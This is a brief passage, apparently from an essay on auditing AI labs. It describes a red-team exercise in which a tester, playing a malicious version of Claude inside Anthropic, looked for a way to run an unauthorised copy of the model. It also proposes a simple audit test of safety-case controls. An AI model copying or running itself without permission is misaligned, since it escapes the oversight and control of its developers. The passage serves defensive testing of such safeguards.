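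Auditors can at least test the safeguards directly. In May 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin described an exercise from METR's work on unreleased models. A tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining being a malicious version of Claude and looking for a way to run a copy of the model without permission. An annual auditor could run a smaller test by submitting a harmless research job without an approved safety case and seeing whether it runs.
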